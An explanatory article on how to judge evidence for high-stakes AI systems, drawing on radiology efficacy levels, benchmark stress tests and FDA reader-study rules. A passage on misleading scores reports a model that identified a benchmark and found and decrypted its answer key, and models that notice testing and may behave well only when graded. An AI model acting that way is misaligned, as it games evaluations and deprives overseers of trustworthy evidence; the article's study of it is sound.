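# Evidence Standards for High-Stakes AI: Lessons from Medical Reader Studies

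## Why a high test score does not settle whether an AI system is ready for use

AI systems now read scans, propose diagnoses, draft legal documents and write software, and they often match or beat trained professionals on tests of these tasks. Evidence standards are the rules a regulator, hospital or buyer uses to decide whether such results justify relying on a system. Medicine has worked on these standards for decades, first for scanners and later for the software that reads their images.

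The same problem now arises for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People consult them in expert-dependent domains, fields such as medicine or law where it takes an expert to judge whether an answer is right. Someone who asks a model about a drug interaction usually cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one, so evidence that the model is reliable must come from a source other than the user's judgement.

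A result from October 2026 shows what is at issue. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). What else would a hospital need to know before its doctors relied on the system? "The model beats doctors" can stand for any of five claims:

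1. The system scores well on a particular set of cases.
2. It does as well as experts on those cases, or better.
3. Experts do better work with the system than without it.
4. The people they serve, such as patients or clients, fare better as a result.
5. All of this stays true over time, while the patients, the users and the system itself change.

The MAI-DxO study supports the first two, but only for simulated cases and with generalists as the experts. It does not show how specialists would have done on the same cases. The simulation did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and a hospital study is still to come.

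A high test score can mislead because a system may answer correctly without using the information the test is meant to assess. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images. On one such benchmark, JAMA, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them, so its score mostly reflects something other than the ability to read images.

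A program's accuracy on its own does not determine how much it helps a radiologist. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and a program finds 70, including ten the radiologist missed. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark and drops none of the original findings, the total rises to 90, even though the program is less accurate than the radiologist. A program that finds exactly the same 80 cancers as the radiologist adds nothing. The benefit depends on whether the program and the radiologist miss different cancers, and on whether the radiologist can tell the program's correct advice from its mistakes.

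### Six levels of efficacy

This way of ordering evidence owes much to radiology. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels at which an imaging technology can be effective. They held that success at each lower level is logically necessary for success at the levels above it but does not guarantee it. The examples in the table follow an imaginary program that marks possible tumours on chest scans.

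| Level | What a study at this level examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Quality and consistency of the output | The program gives the same marks when it processes the same scan twice |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How often the finding is right | It marks 90 of 100 scans that show a confirmed tumour |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the information changes the clinician's judgement | A radiologist who had thought a scan normal looks again and calls it suspicious |
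| 4. Therapeutic | Whether the patient's care changes | The doctor orders a biopsy that the patient would otherwise not have had |
| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients live longer or better | Fewer patients die of lung cancer |
| 6. Societal | Whether the benefit justifies the cost | The health service pays an acceptable price for each added year of healthy life |

In 1991 a person had to interpret an image before it was of any use, so the second level already included a human reader. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used a version adapted to AI, in which the second level covers the accuracy of the software alone and comparing radiologists with and without it belongs to the third. The change is sensible, but a product can now pass level 2 without any clinician using it.

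Many radiology AI products have little published evidence beyond accuracy. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. They found no studies for 34% of the products, evidence only at level 1 or 2 for 35%, and evidence at higher levels for 31%. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 57% dealt with accuracy (level 2) and about 24% with higher levels. The published record probably understates what exists, because European law also requires makers to supply clinical evidence that is not made public, but a hospital choosing a product can use only the published evidence.

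The first two of the five claims are at level 2, the third is at level 3 and the fourth is at level 5. Changes in care (level 4) link better judgement to better health, but that link can fail. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a review, warns that researchers who measure accuracy often assume that treatment is beneficial, and that this assumption is often invalid. A joint statement by several radiology societies, *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, gives an example. An excellent, expertly read MRI scan of a healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of non-specific back pain may do less good than an average head scan of a young painter who has fallen from a ladder. The back scan does well at levels 1 and 2, but the patient may gain little from it.

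The 1991 scheme has no separate level for the fifth claim, lasting performance. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, a later adaptation for AI, adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because findings from one hospital may not carry over to another. Similarly, findings from one hospital may no longer hold there after it buys new scanners or begins to serve a different population.

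### How to measure accuracy, and what it leaves out

Most published evidence concerns accuracy, which is often measured by sensitivity and specificity. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of detection software, gives the usual definitions. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive in people who have the condition, and specificity is the probability that it is negative in people who do not.

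Many systems give each case a score, say from 0 to 100, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease, which raises sensitivity, but it also causes more false alarms, which lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUC covers every threshold, it is useful for comparing systems before anyone has chosen one, but it does not show how many cancers a clinic will miss, or how many healthy people it will call back,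 at the threshold it uses.

Sensitivity and specificity also do not show how likely a positive result is to be right, which is what a patient who receives one will want to know. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. To illustrate, we can apply a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 10,000 people in two settings.

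| | Half have the disease | 5 in 1,000 have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| True positives | 4,500 | 45 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 5 |
| False positives | 500 | 995 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 4,500 of 5,000, or 90% | 45 of 1,040, or about 4% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 4,500 of 5,000, or 90% | 8,955 of 8,960, or 99.9% |

The test is equally good in both columns. In the second, though, there are 199 healthy people for every sick one, and a tenth of a very large group swamps nine tenths of a very small one. With prevalence *p*, the general formula is:

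positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If 5 in 1,000 people have the disease and sensitivity is still 90%, specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for even half of the positive results to be right. The high percentage of negative results that are right can also be misleading, because a program that called everybody healthy would be right 99.5% of the time without finding any disease.

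Test sets rarely have the same mix of cases as ordinary practice. At a prevalence of 5 in 1,000, a study that needs 50 diseased patients would have to enrol about 10,000 people, so researchers commonly include a higher proportion of diseased cases than occurs in practice, a step known as enrichment. This is reasonable as long as nobody applies the study's predictive values to ordinary use. Outside medicine, too, a model that spots fraudulent contracts in a test set where half are fraudulent will mostly raise false alarms in an office where hardly any are.

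### The role of the system and its intended use

The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on the system's role. US device rules, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treat several roles separately.

Detection software marks places on an image that a clinician should look at. It does not recommend a diagnosis or replace the radiologist's review, and its maker must show that readers perform better with it. The software's accuracy is only one factor in their performance. The FDA also lists the number, size and shape of the marks, and whether they appear during the reading or after it. Diagnostic software, which some products combine with detection, characterises a finding, for instance by how suspicious a lesion looks, but the clinician still makes the decision.

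Triage software sorts scans by urgency and alerts clinicians to those that should not wait. It does not mark locations on a scan or remove scans from the queue. Its claimed benefit is about time, so its maker has to show, for example, that clinicians get to urgent scans sooner. A program could achieve this without helping anyone read the scans better.

Finally, a system can act alone. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, reports that the first AI devices authorised for autonomous use in the US were for eye care. One of them, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes.

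Software with a sensitivity of 90% misses ten in every hundred positive cases, but the consequences depend on its role. If triage software misses an urgent scan, a radiologist still reads it, but in its ordinary turn. If detection software misses a tumour, the radiologist may still see it, unless the lack of a mark has created false confidence. If an autonomous system misses a patient's disease, the patient may go home believing they are well.

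A system's intended use is the task, user, population and setting for which its maker offers it. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), a database entry on the device IDx-DR, contains a good example of a precise statement of intended use. The device is for healthcare providers to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease, using pictures taken with one named camera. Each of these conditions limits what the evidence has to cover. A study of people who already knew they had eye disease would not support this use, however well the device did in it.

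In US law, a device's intended use depends on more than its label. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines it as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, spoken statements or the product's design can show that intent, so a disclaimer is not necessarily decisive if the firm's marketing contradicts it. But a firm's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for something else does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

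General-purpose models are hard to place in this scheme because a user can ask the same model to list patients in order of urgency, make a diagnosis, or advise on whether to see a doctor at all. These roles have different users, and a good score in one is weak evidence of how well the model will do in the others.

### Why medicine compares readers with themselves

The standard "as good as an expert" varies, because experts disagree with each other and a single expert's habits change with the cases.

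*Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes an FDA project called VIPER that measured both effects. Certified mammography readers interpreted images from 716 women with dense breasts from an earlier clinical trial. The project ran five sub-studies with 20 readers each and set the share of cancers at 11%, 29% or 50%. The readers differed widely in how many cancers they caught and how many healthy women they recalled. In the sets with especially difficult healthy cases, some readers performed worse than chance.

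As cancers became more common in the sets, readers on average recalled more women, both with and without cancer. The ROC curves barely changed, so readers were about as good at telling who had cancer, but they had lowered their threshold for recall. Specificity was highest in the original trial, where cancer was rarest. An AI system could therefore seem to have higher or lower specificity than radiologists partly because of which radiologists took part and how many cancers the set contained.

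The same variation can spoil a test of whether a device helps. If one radiologist works with the software and another without it, any difference in their results may come from the radiologists rather than the software. A reader study avoids this by having clinicians interpret the same cases under two or more conditions, usually with and without the device, so that each reader can serve as their own comparison. One reader would still be too few, since that reader might be unusually cautious or easy to persuade. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, health authorities often expect a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study because readers vary. In an MRMC study, several clinicians read many cases, and the analysis treats both the clinicians and the cases as samples, so that the result applies to clinicians and patients who were not in the study.

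## What a test on a fixed set of cases can show

A standalone test measures an AI system's output on a fixed set of cases, with no human user. Benchmarks, the published tests developers use to compare their models, are standalone tests. A tester collects the cases, determines the correct answer to each using a reference standard (such as a biopsy or a panel of experts), runs the system on all of them, and counts how often it is right.

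Once the cases and answers exist, another run takes little more than computing time. A tester can give next year's model exactly the same cases as this year's, which is impossible with live patients, and can include diseases so rare that a single clinic might see one case in a decade. Larger samples also give more precise estimates. If a system is right on 90% of a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points with 100 cases, two with 1,000 and 0.6 with 10,000. Detecting rare but dangerous mistakes requires especially large samples. A system that makes none in *n* cases may still have a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, so a system with no such mistakes in 300 cases could still make one in every hundred.

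A bad result can be more conclusive than a good one. If a system meant to work alone misses a third of the tumours in a fair sample, a hospital can reject it without running a trial. Low accuracy is less decisive for a system meant to assist a radiologist, because the system may still catch tumours the radiologist misses. A good result justifies only moving on to the next kind of study, and only if the system got its score by doing the task rather than by using a shortcut.

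### Stress tests of medical benchmarks

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research checked that condition by altering benchmark questions in ways that should have a predictable effect. For example, if a question depends on an X-ray, a model without the X-ray should do no better than chance. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-VL2 and three older OpenAI models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table gives the percentage of right answers for all but DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with the images.

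| Model | All NEJM questions: with image / without | 175 questions that need the image: with / without | 40 questions: original image / swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 | 83.3 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 | 80.8 / 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 | 76.7 / 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 | 71.7 / 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 | 36.7 / 41.7 |

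On the full NEJM set, most of the models lost 9 to 15 points without the images. Answering correctly without an image is not necessarily a fault, because the written description can legitimately point to the answer. For example, a productive cough and a fever make pneumonia likely before anyone looks at a scan. The team therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed require the image and whose text gave no clues. Without the images, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all scored about 37% on these questions, while random guessing among the five options would score 20%.

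GPT-4o was the most cautious model on these questions, usually refusing to answer without the image. A doctor would want it to refuse, but the test counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so GPT-4o came last with a score of 3.4%.

To find out where the extra points came from, the researchers changed the answer options. Shuffling their order lowered the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by between four and six points when they had no image. Differences of that size on 175 questions could be partly chance. Replacing the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions had a much clearer effect. As the number of replacements rose from none to four, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the level expected from guessing, while its score with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The original wrong options must therefore have contained clues to the answer. Gu and colleagues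 suspect that the models had learned associations between questions and options, or had memorized questions available online. When the researchers replaced a single wrong option with the word "Unknown", every model except o3 scored higher without the image. The models apparently treated "Unknown", which was the honest answer, as one more option to eliminate.

In another test, the researchers kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a wrong option correct. Four of the five models in the table lost between 24 and 34 points. The team concedes that the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, well above chance. These results suggest that models rely partly on familiar pairings of image and answer, but not that they ignore the image.

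On about 100 questions, asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. When the team read the explanations, it found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model used the image.

The benchmarks differ in what they require. Three board-certified clinicians rated each one on ten scales, five about reasoning (such as the number of steps and how much uncertainty the task involves) and five about images (such as how much visual detail a reader needs). NEJM ranked high on both. JAMA required substantial reasoning, but readers could solve most of it from the text, while VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, required the image but little inference. GPT-5 had its best score, 87.4%, on OmniMedVQA, which ranked low on both. An average over such benchmarks would hide the difference between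 reading a difficult scan and naming an organ, so Gu and colleagues want each benchmark to come with ratings like these and each model's results to be broken down by them.

### Newer models without the images

Later studies repeated the image-removal test on newer models, with similar results. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer this way. The models rarely mentioned that the images were missing. When asked to diagnose from heart traces and skin photographs that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often named heart attack or melanoma, so a failed upload could send a healthy person for urgent care.

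In *MedQA-MM* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% from the answer options alone, 61.6% with the question text added, and 73.3% with the image as well. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested a text-only model on 2,548 questions about chest X-rays. It got 55.3% right, compared with 68.8% for the best model with access to the X-rays. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on harder science questions. Images mattered more there, and average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% without them. Even so, the models acknowledged in only 9.2% of their answers that a necessary image was missing.

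A model can score well on a medical imaging test without using the images, even when the test questions are kept secret. Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only model and trained it on the public practice questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. Without seeing any X-rays, it outscored every frontier model on the held-out test questions and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model was released a year before the benchmark, so it had almost certainly never seen the test questions, but they came from the same process as the practice questions and had the same giveaways in wording and structure. A tester can detect this problem with little effort by running the whole test with the key evidence removed and publishing that score next to the real one.

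### ClinEdge: real patients and known outcomes

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tried to get closer to clinical work in *ClinEdge*, which uses 32 cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics. The reference standard for each case is the imaging report, what surgeons found if they operated, and the treatment that resolved the problem. Clinicians chose only cases with a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook or a history that contradicts the scan.

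An orthopaedic surgeon graded every answer, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed all the grades. For the 21 open questions, an answer passed if acting on it as written would have been acceptable care. For the 11 multiple-choice questions, the system had to pick the right option and read the image correctly. The team used the public chat products at their highest reasoning settings, because patients and junior clinicians use these models in that form.

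| System | Cases passed, of 32 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 8 (25%) | 13–42% |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 (25%) | 13–42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 (22%) | 11–39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 (22%) | 11–39% |
| Perplexity Sonar 2 | 7 (22%) | 11–39% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 (16%) | 7–32% |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 (16%) | 7–32% |

The test has too few cases to rank the systems, but they clearly performed poorly. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases, and none expressed doubt on any case it failed. One patient was a 73-year-old woman with a swollen, painful knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but from the same X-ray some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, which the graders judged wholly unnecessary.

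Grading how the systems read the image, as well as their final choice, changed the results. On one multiple-choice case, all seven systems picked the right option, so an ordinary benchmark would have recorded 100%, but three failed because they had misread the image. Results also depended on the form of the question. Six patients appeared once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open question, and in 16 of the 42 pairs of answers, the system passed one form and failed the other. Neither form was consistently easier. A system can pass an open question by mentioning every reasonable plan, and a list of options can hint at a finding the system had overlooked.

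ClinEdge can show that these systems fail on certain hard cases, but its overall pass rate of 21% does not measure their everyday error rate. No physicians answered the same cases, so the study cannot show that doctors would do better, although ClinEdge states that a surgical trainee should be able to manage them. The study also recorded only one answer per system per case, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

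Another problem with the multiple-choice questions is that several of the wrong options are mistakes AI systems had made on the open versions. Sharma and colleagues report that most systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 questions, and conclude that asking a second vendor does not provide a real second opinion. Systems may well share blind spots, since they also missed the same fractures on open questions, but options built from their own errors would exaggerate the overlap. For much the same reason, the FDA advises makers of detection software against adding test cases based on the device's performance.

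### Tests graded by rubric

Many current medical benchmarks grade written advice rather than multiple-choice answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, gives a model realistic health conversations and scores each reply against criteria written by physicians. A reply might earn points for asking how long a pain has lasted, or for telling the user to seek emergency care. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, is based on real chats with clinicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how the company uses both benchmarks to measure accuracy, communication, completeness and when a reply sends the user to a doctor.

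Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 scored 60%, according to The Decoder. In a later comparison by OpenAI, GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2%. It also scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of challenging conversations, and 95.7% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

A HealthBench score and a ClinEdge pass rate measure different things. A rubric can measure whether a reply contains what physicians think it should, across far more situations than 32 cases can cover, but it cannot measure whether the advice matched what was wrong with the patient, because nobody followed a patient up. Most of the evidence is also given as text, so the model never has to find a fracture. OpenAI warned that its early comparison with physicians may have favoured the models, because doctors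 do not normally answer medical questions in long chat messages.

### How scores come to mislead

A model that saw the test cases in training can answer from memory. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. A model reads a problem description and the project's code and writes a fix, and automated checks test whether it works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had helped prepare the set in 2024, said in February 2026 that the set had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Together, these faults can favor a model that remembers the project's original fix, which passes even a faulty check, over one that works out a different but equally good fix.

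Contamination can also happen during the test if the model can search the web. In a run of 1,266 problems with Claude Opus 4.6, nine answers came from material that had leaked onto public pages, according to Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. On two other problems, the model identified the benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers. Eleven problems hardly change the total score, but unintended solutions were 3.7 times as common when several agents worked together, because they searched more.

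A test also stops distinguishing good models from better ones when they all score near the maximum. OpenEvidence's model Darwin achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical examination questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Outside medicine, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. HealthBench Consensus is nearly at that point. In OpenAI's comparison, the seven models scored between 88.7% and 96.5% on it, but between 0 and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard. Near the top of the scale, errors in the answer key can affect results as much as the models' own errors.

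The cases in a fixed set can also differ from those met in use. An examination question has one right answer, and its author has already selected the relevant facts. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that near-perfect examination results therefore fail to reflect clinical practice, and instead organises its tests by what clinicians do, such as planning treatment, writing notes and explaining things to patients. The same gap appears outside medicine. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. ClinEdge, by contrast, is harder than ordinary practice because it leaves out the easy cases.

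A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* (October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed this and told the safety researchers. In a later test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test software. Astra never tried to use the shortcut, while its predecessor tried to most of the time. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade it. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that respects limits from one that respects them only when it expects to be graded, though this does not prove that Astra would misbehave unobserved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed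 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

For medical questions, this worry is mostly about effort and caution, since a model cannot increase its knowledge at will. It might answer a tidy exam question more carefully than a hurried message from a patient. Similarly, the FDA notes that clinicians may read cases differently when they know that no patient's care depends on the result.

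### The FDA's rules for reusing test cases

Developers can make a test's scores unreliable by reusing it, even if they never train on its cases. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them all on the same 200 cases. If their mistakes are independent, the top scorer will get about 85% by luck. If the company then submits that version with that score, it will overstate the program's accuracy by about five percentage points.

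The FDA discourages makers of detection software from reusing test cases after retraining the software, and encourages them to collect new ones. Because good cases are scarce, its guidance also sets out controls for makers who want to reuse some. The guidance is not binding, but it is stricter than common practice in AI.

| FDA control | Practice in AI benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Draw test cases at random from a larger pool that grows over time | Sharma and colleagues plan to add cases to ClinEdge, but clinicians choose them by hand |
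| Allow each case only a small, fixed number of uses | Neither ClinEdge nor SWE-bench Verified sets a limit |
| Keep cases and detailed results from the developers (a "firewall") | ClinEdge withholds 28 of its 32 cases; HealthBench and SWE-bench Verified are public |
| Log every access, with who had it and what the results were | ClinEdge keeps a log of its 224 graded answers |
| Report results separately for reused and fresh cases | *Science Edge Evaluation* reports a public subset alongside the full set |

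The FDA also asks makers to retire cases from outdated equipment and to use new readers in each new reader study. The log has to include results the maker never submitted, so all 20 attempts in the example above would appear in it.

Separate reporting is the easiest of these controls to copy. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 495 of all 1,116 questions and 465 of the 1,049 public ones (44.3%), which leaves 30 of the 67 non-public ones (44.8%). A model that had memorised the public questions should do clearly worse on the others, and Opus 5 did not. But with 67 non-public questions, the margin of error is about 12 points, so this check would detect heavy memorisation but miss a modest amount.

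A firewall is harder to build for a frontier model than for a scanner program. A device maker can give its finished software to a separate team, which runs it on a computer the developers cannot reach. Most frontier models run on their developer's own servers, so the first test already sends the questions there. ClinEdge ran its withheld cases through seven companies' chat products. It also saved every conversation as a link that anyone could replay, so the withheld cases stay secret only if their links are kept private. A tester could contract with the developer not to keep or study the questions, or run the model on hardware that a third party controls. Without either safeguard, it is safer to assume that a case is new to the developer only the first time it is used.

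## How a reader study is designed

A standalone test evaluates a device without a clinician, so it cannot show whether the device helps clinicians do better work. A reader study includes clinicians, which introduces new sources of error. Readers learn as they go, remember cases from earlier sessions, and may behave differently when no patient depends on them. The FDA's 2022 guidance for makers of detection software explains how to plan a study that limits these effects.

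The VIPER project is a good example because its results can be compared with those of DMIST, the clinical trial that supplied its mammograms. DMIST compared digital mammograms with the older film kind. It enrolled 49,528 women because cancer is so rare among women who attend screening that a much smaller trial could have missed a real difference. According to *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, by Gallas, Chen and colleagues, no single manufacturer can afford a trial of that size, so many turn to laboratory studies. VIPER tested whether a laboratory study could stand in for the trial. It compared reading film with reading digital images, and a study of AI software would compare reading with and without the software, but the design problems are otherwise the same.

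### Fixing the question in advance

A reader study starts with a protocol. The FDA wants the protocol to state the hypothesis, the endpoints (the measurements that will decide the result), what will count as success, how many readers and cases the study needs and why, and how the team will analyse the data. The agency also recommends that makers ask it to review the protocol before they begin the study.

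For detection software, the FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, as part of the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. It is useful to report the AUC alongside sensitivity and specificity because software can raise sensitivity just by making readers nervous, so that they recall more people, both sick and healthy. Such software would leave the AUC unchanged, and the additional false alarms would lower specificity.

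A team that decides after a study which result matters can nearly always find one that looks good. Each of VIPER's five sub-studies compared film with digital. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, Gallas and colleagues decided beforehand that each sub-study had to reach a significance level of 1%. In one sub-study, film came out ahead with a p-value of 0.047, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4.7% of the time. This result would have passed the usual 5% threshold, but it missed the 1% level and so did not count as a finding that film was better.

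The protocol also has to justify the size of the study. DMIST had found that digital mammography had an AUC 0.11 higher than film among women with dense breasts, the group VIPER examined. The VIPER team chose enough readers and cases to have an 86% chance of detecting a difference that large.

### The comparison and the readers

The control arm is what the study compares the device against. The FDA generally considers reading without the device the most relevant comparison, but for software meant to serve as a second reader, it also suggests double reading by two clinicians. The choice of control can determine the result. In the public screening programme of New South Wales, two people read every mammogram independently. A hospital there that wants to replace one of them with software needs a study that compares one person using the software with two people, not with a single reader.

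Readers should resemble the people who will use the device. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave the same 200 mammograms to 21 radiologists who routinely read them and seven who did not. Both groups caught about 84% of the cancers, but average specificity was 66% among the routine readers and 56% among the others. A maker who recruits only specialists may get the baseline wrong for a general hospital. Specialists can also be a small minority of actual users. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) studied 83 US radiologists, only 6% of whom described themselves as breast imaging specialists.

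Before the study begins, readers need to practice with the device, the task and the rating scale on cases that do not appear in the test. Otherwise, they will learn during the study. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* describes mammogram readers who had one day of training in a shortened form of breast MRI. Those new to breast MRI kept improving during the test even though nobody told them which answers were right, but experienced readers did not. If such novices read first without a device and then with it, their learning would look like a benefit of the device.

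### Recording and scoring the answers

Readers in VIPER first answered the question "Would you recall this patient?" They then scored how likely cancer seemed, using one 101-point scale after a "yes" and another after a "no". The researchers calculated sensitivity and specificity from the yes-or-no decisions, and the ROC curve from the scores. The scores could not contradict the decisions, because every patient a reader recalled ranked above every patient that reader did not recall. The FDA also wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit clinical decision, since a researcher who picks a cut-off on a rating scale is guessing what the reader would have done.

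Radiologists do not normally score patients on a 202-point scale. Gallas advises telling them that the study is not evaluating them, and that their scores are used to rank patients and need not be true probabilities.

The protocol must also define a correct answer. For example, a radiologist might recall a woman with cancer in her left breast because of a shadow in the right. Miglioretti and colleagues scored such a case as a success when they counted women and a miss when they counted breasts. Small differences in how readers mark lesions can also greatly affect their scores. In a laboratory study by Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, one radiologist recalled 75% of the cancer cases but scored only 36% for marking lesions. This radiologist tended to mark a lesion in just one of the two views of the breast,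 which is enough to recall a patient in practice but broke the study's instructions.

### Sequential and cross-over reading

In a sequential design, the reader interprets a case without the device, records an answer, then sees the device's output and may revise the answer. The two readings are minutes apart, so the reader's mood, tiredness and strictness hardly change between them. The design suits software that clinicians will consult only after their own reading.

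A sequential study credits the device with anything the reader finds just by looking a second time. If a radiologist would find three more cancers in every hundred by looking again without help, all three would count toward the device's benefit. Readers also know help is coming, so they may put less effort into the unaided reading or leave doubtful findings for later, which makes the device look more useful than it is. To counter this, the FDA suggests randomly assigning some cases to unaided reading only, and revealing each assignment only after the reader has recorded an unaided answer. Readers then have a reason to take every first reading seriously.

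In a cross-over design, each reader interprets every assigned case in two separate sessions. In the first session, the reader uses the device for half of the cases and works alone on the rest. The halves swap in the second session. This design suits software whose marks are visible throughout the reading. If readers are unsettled in the first session and score two points lower, the aided and unaided averages each fall by one point, so the difference between them stays the same. If everyone had worked alone in the first session, the study would have overstated the device's benefit by two points. The design does add random variation, since a reader may be stricter on one day than on another.

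Memory is the main source of bias in a cross-over design. A radiologist who recognises a scan from the first session may recall the device's mark or their own earlier answer. The FDA therefore recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions, known as a washout period, and asks anyone who uses a different gap for supporting data. The shortest gap in VIPER was 27 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

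There is little evidence about how long the gap needs to be. *Systematic review* (2012) screened more than 11,000 abstracts on bias in imaging studies and found 12 relevant studies, which showed no sign that memory had affected results. Twelve studies are too few to be very reassuring, and they concern ordinary scans. A long and unusual case history may well be easier to remember than one mammogram among hundreds.

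Randomisation spreads out effects that nobody anticipated. The FDA asks makers to randomise readers, cases and reading conditions, and mentions the Latin square as a way to do so. With three conditions, one group of readers might follow the order A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, so that each condition comes first, second and third equally often.

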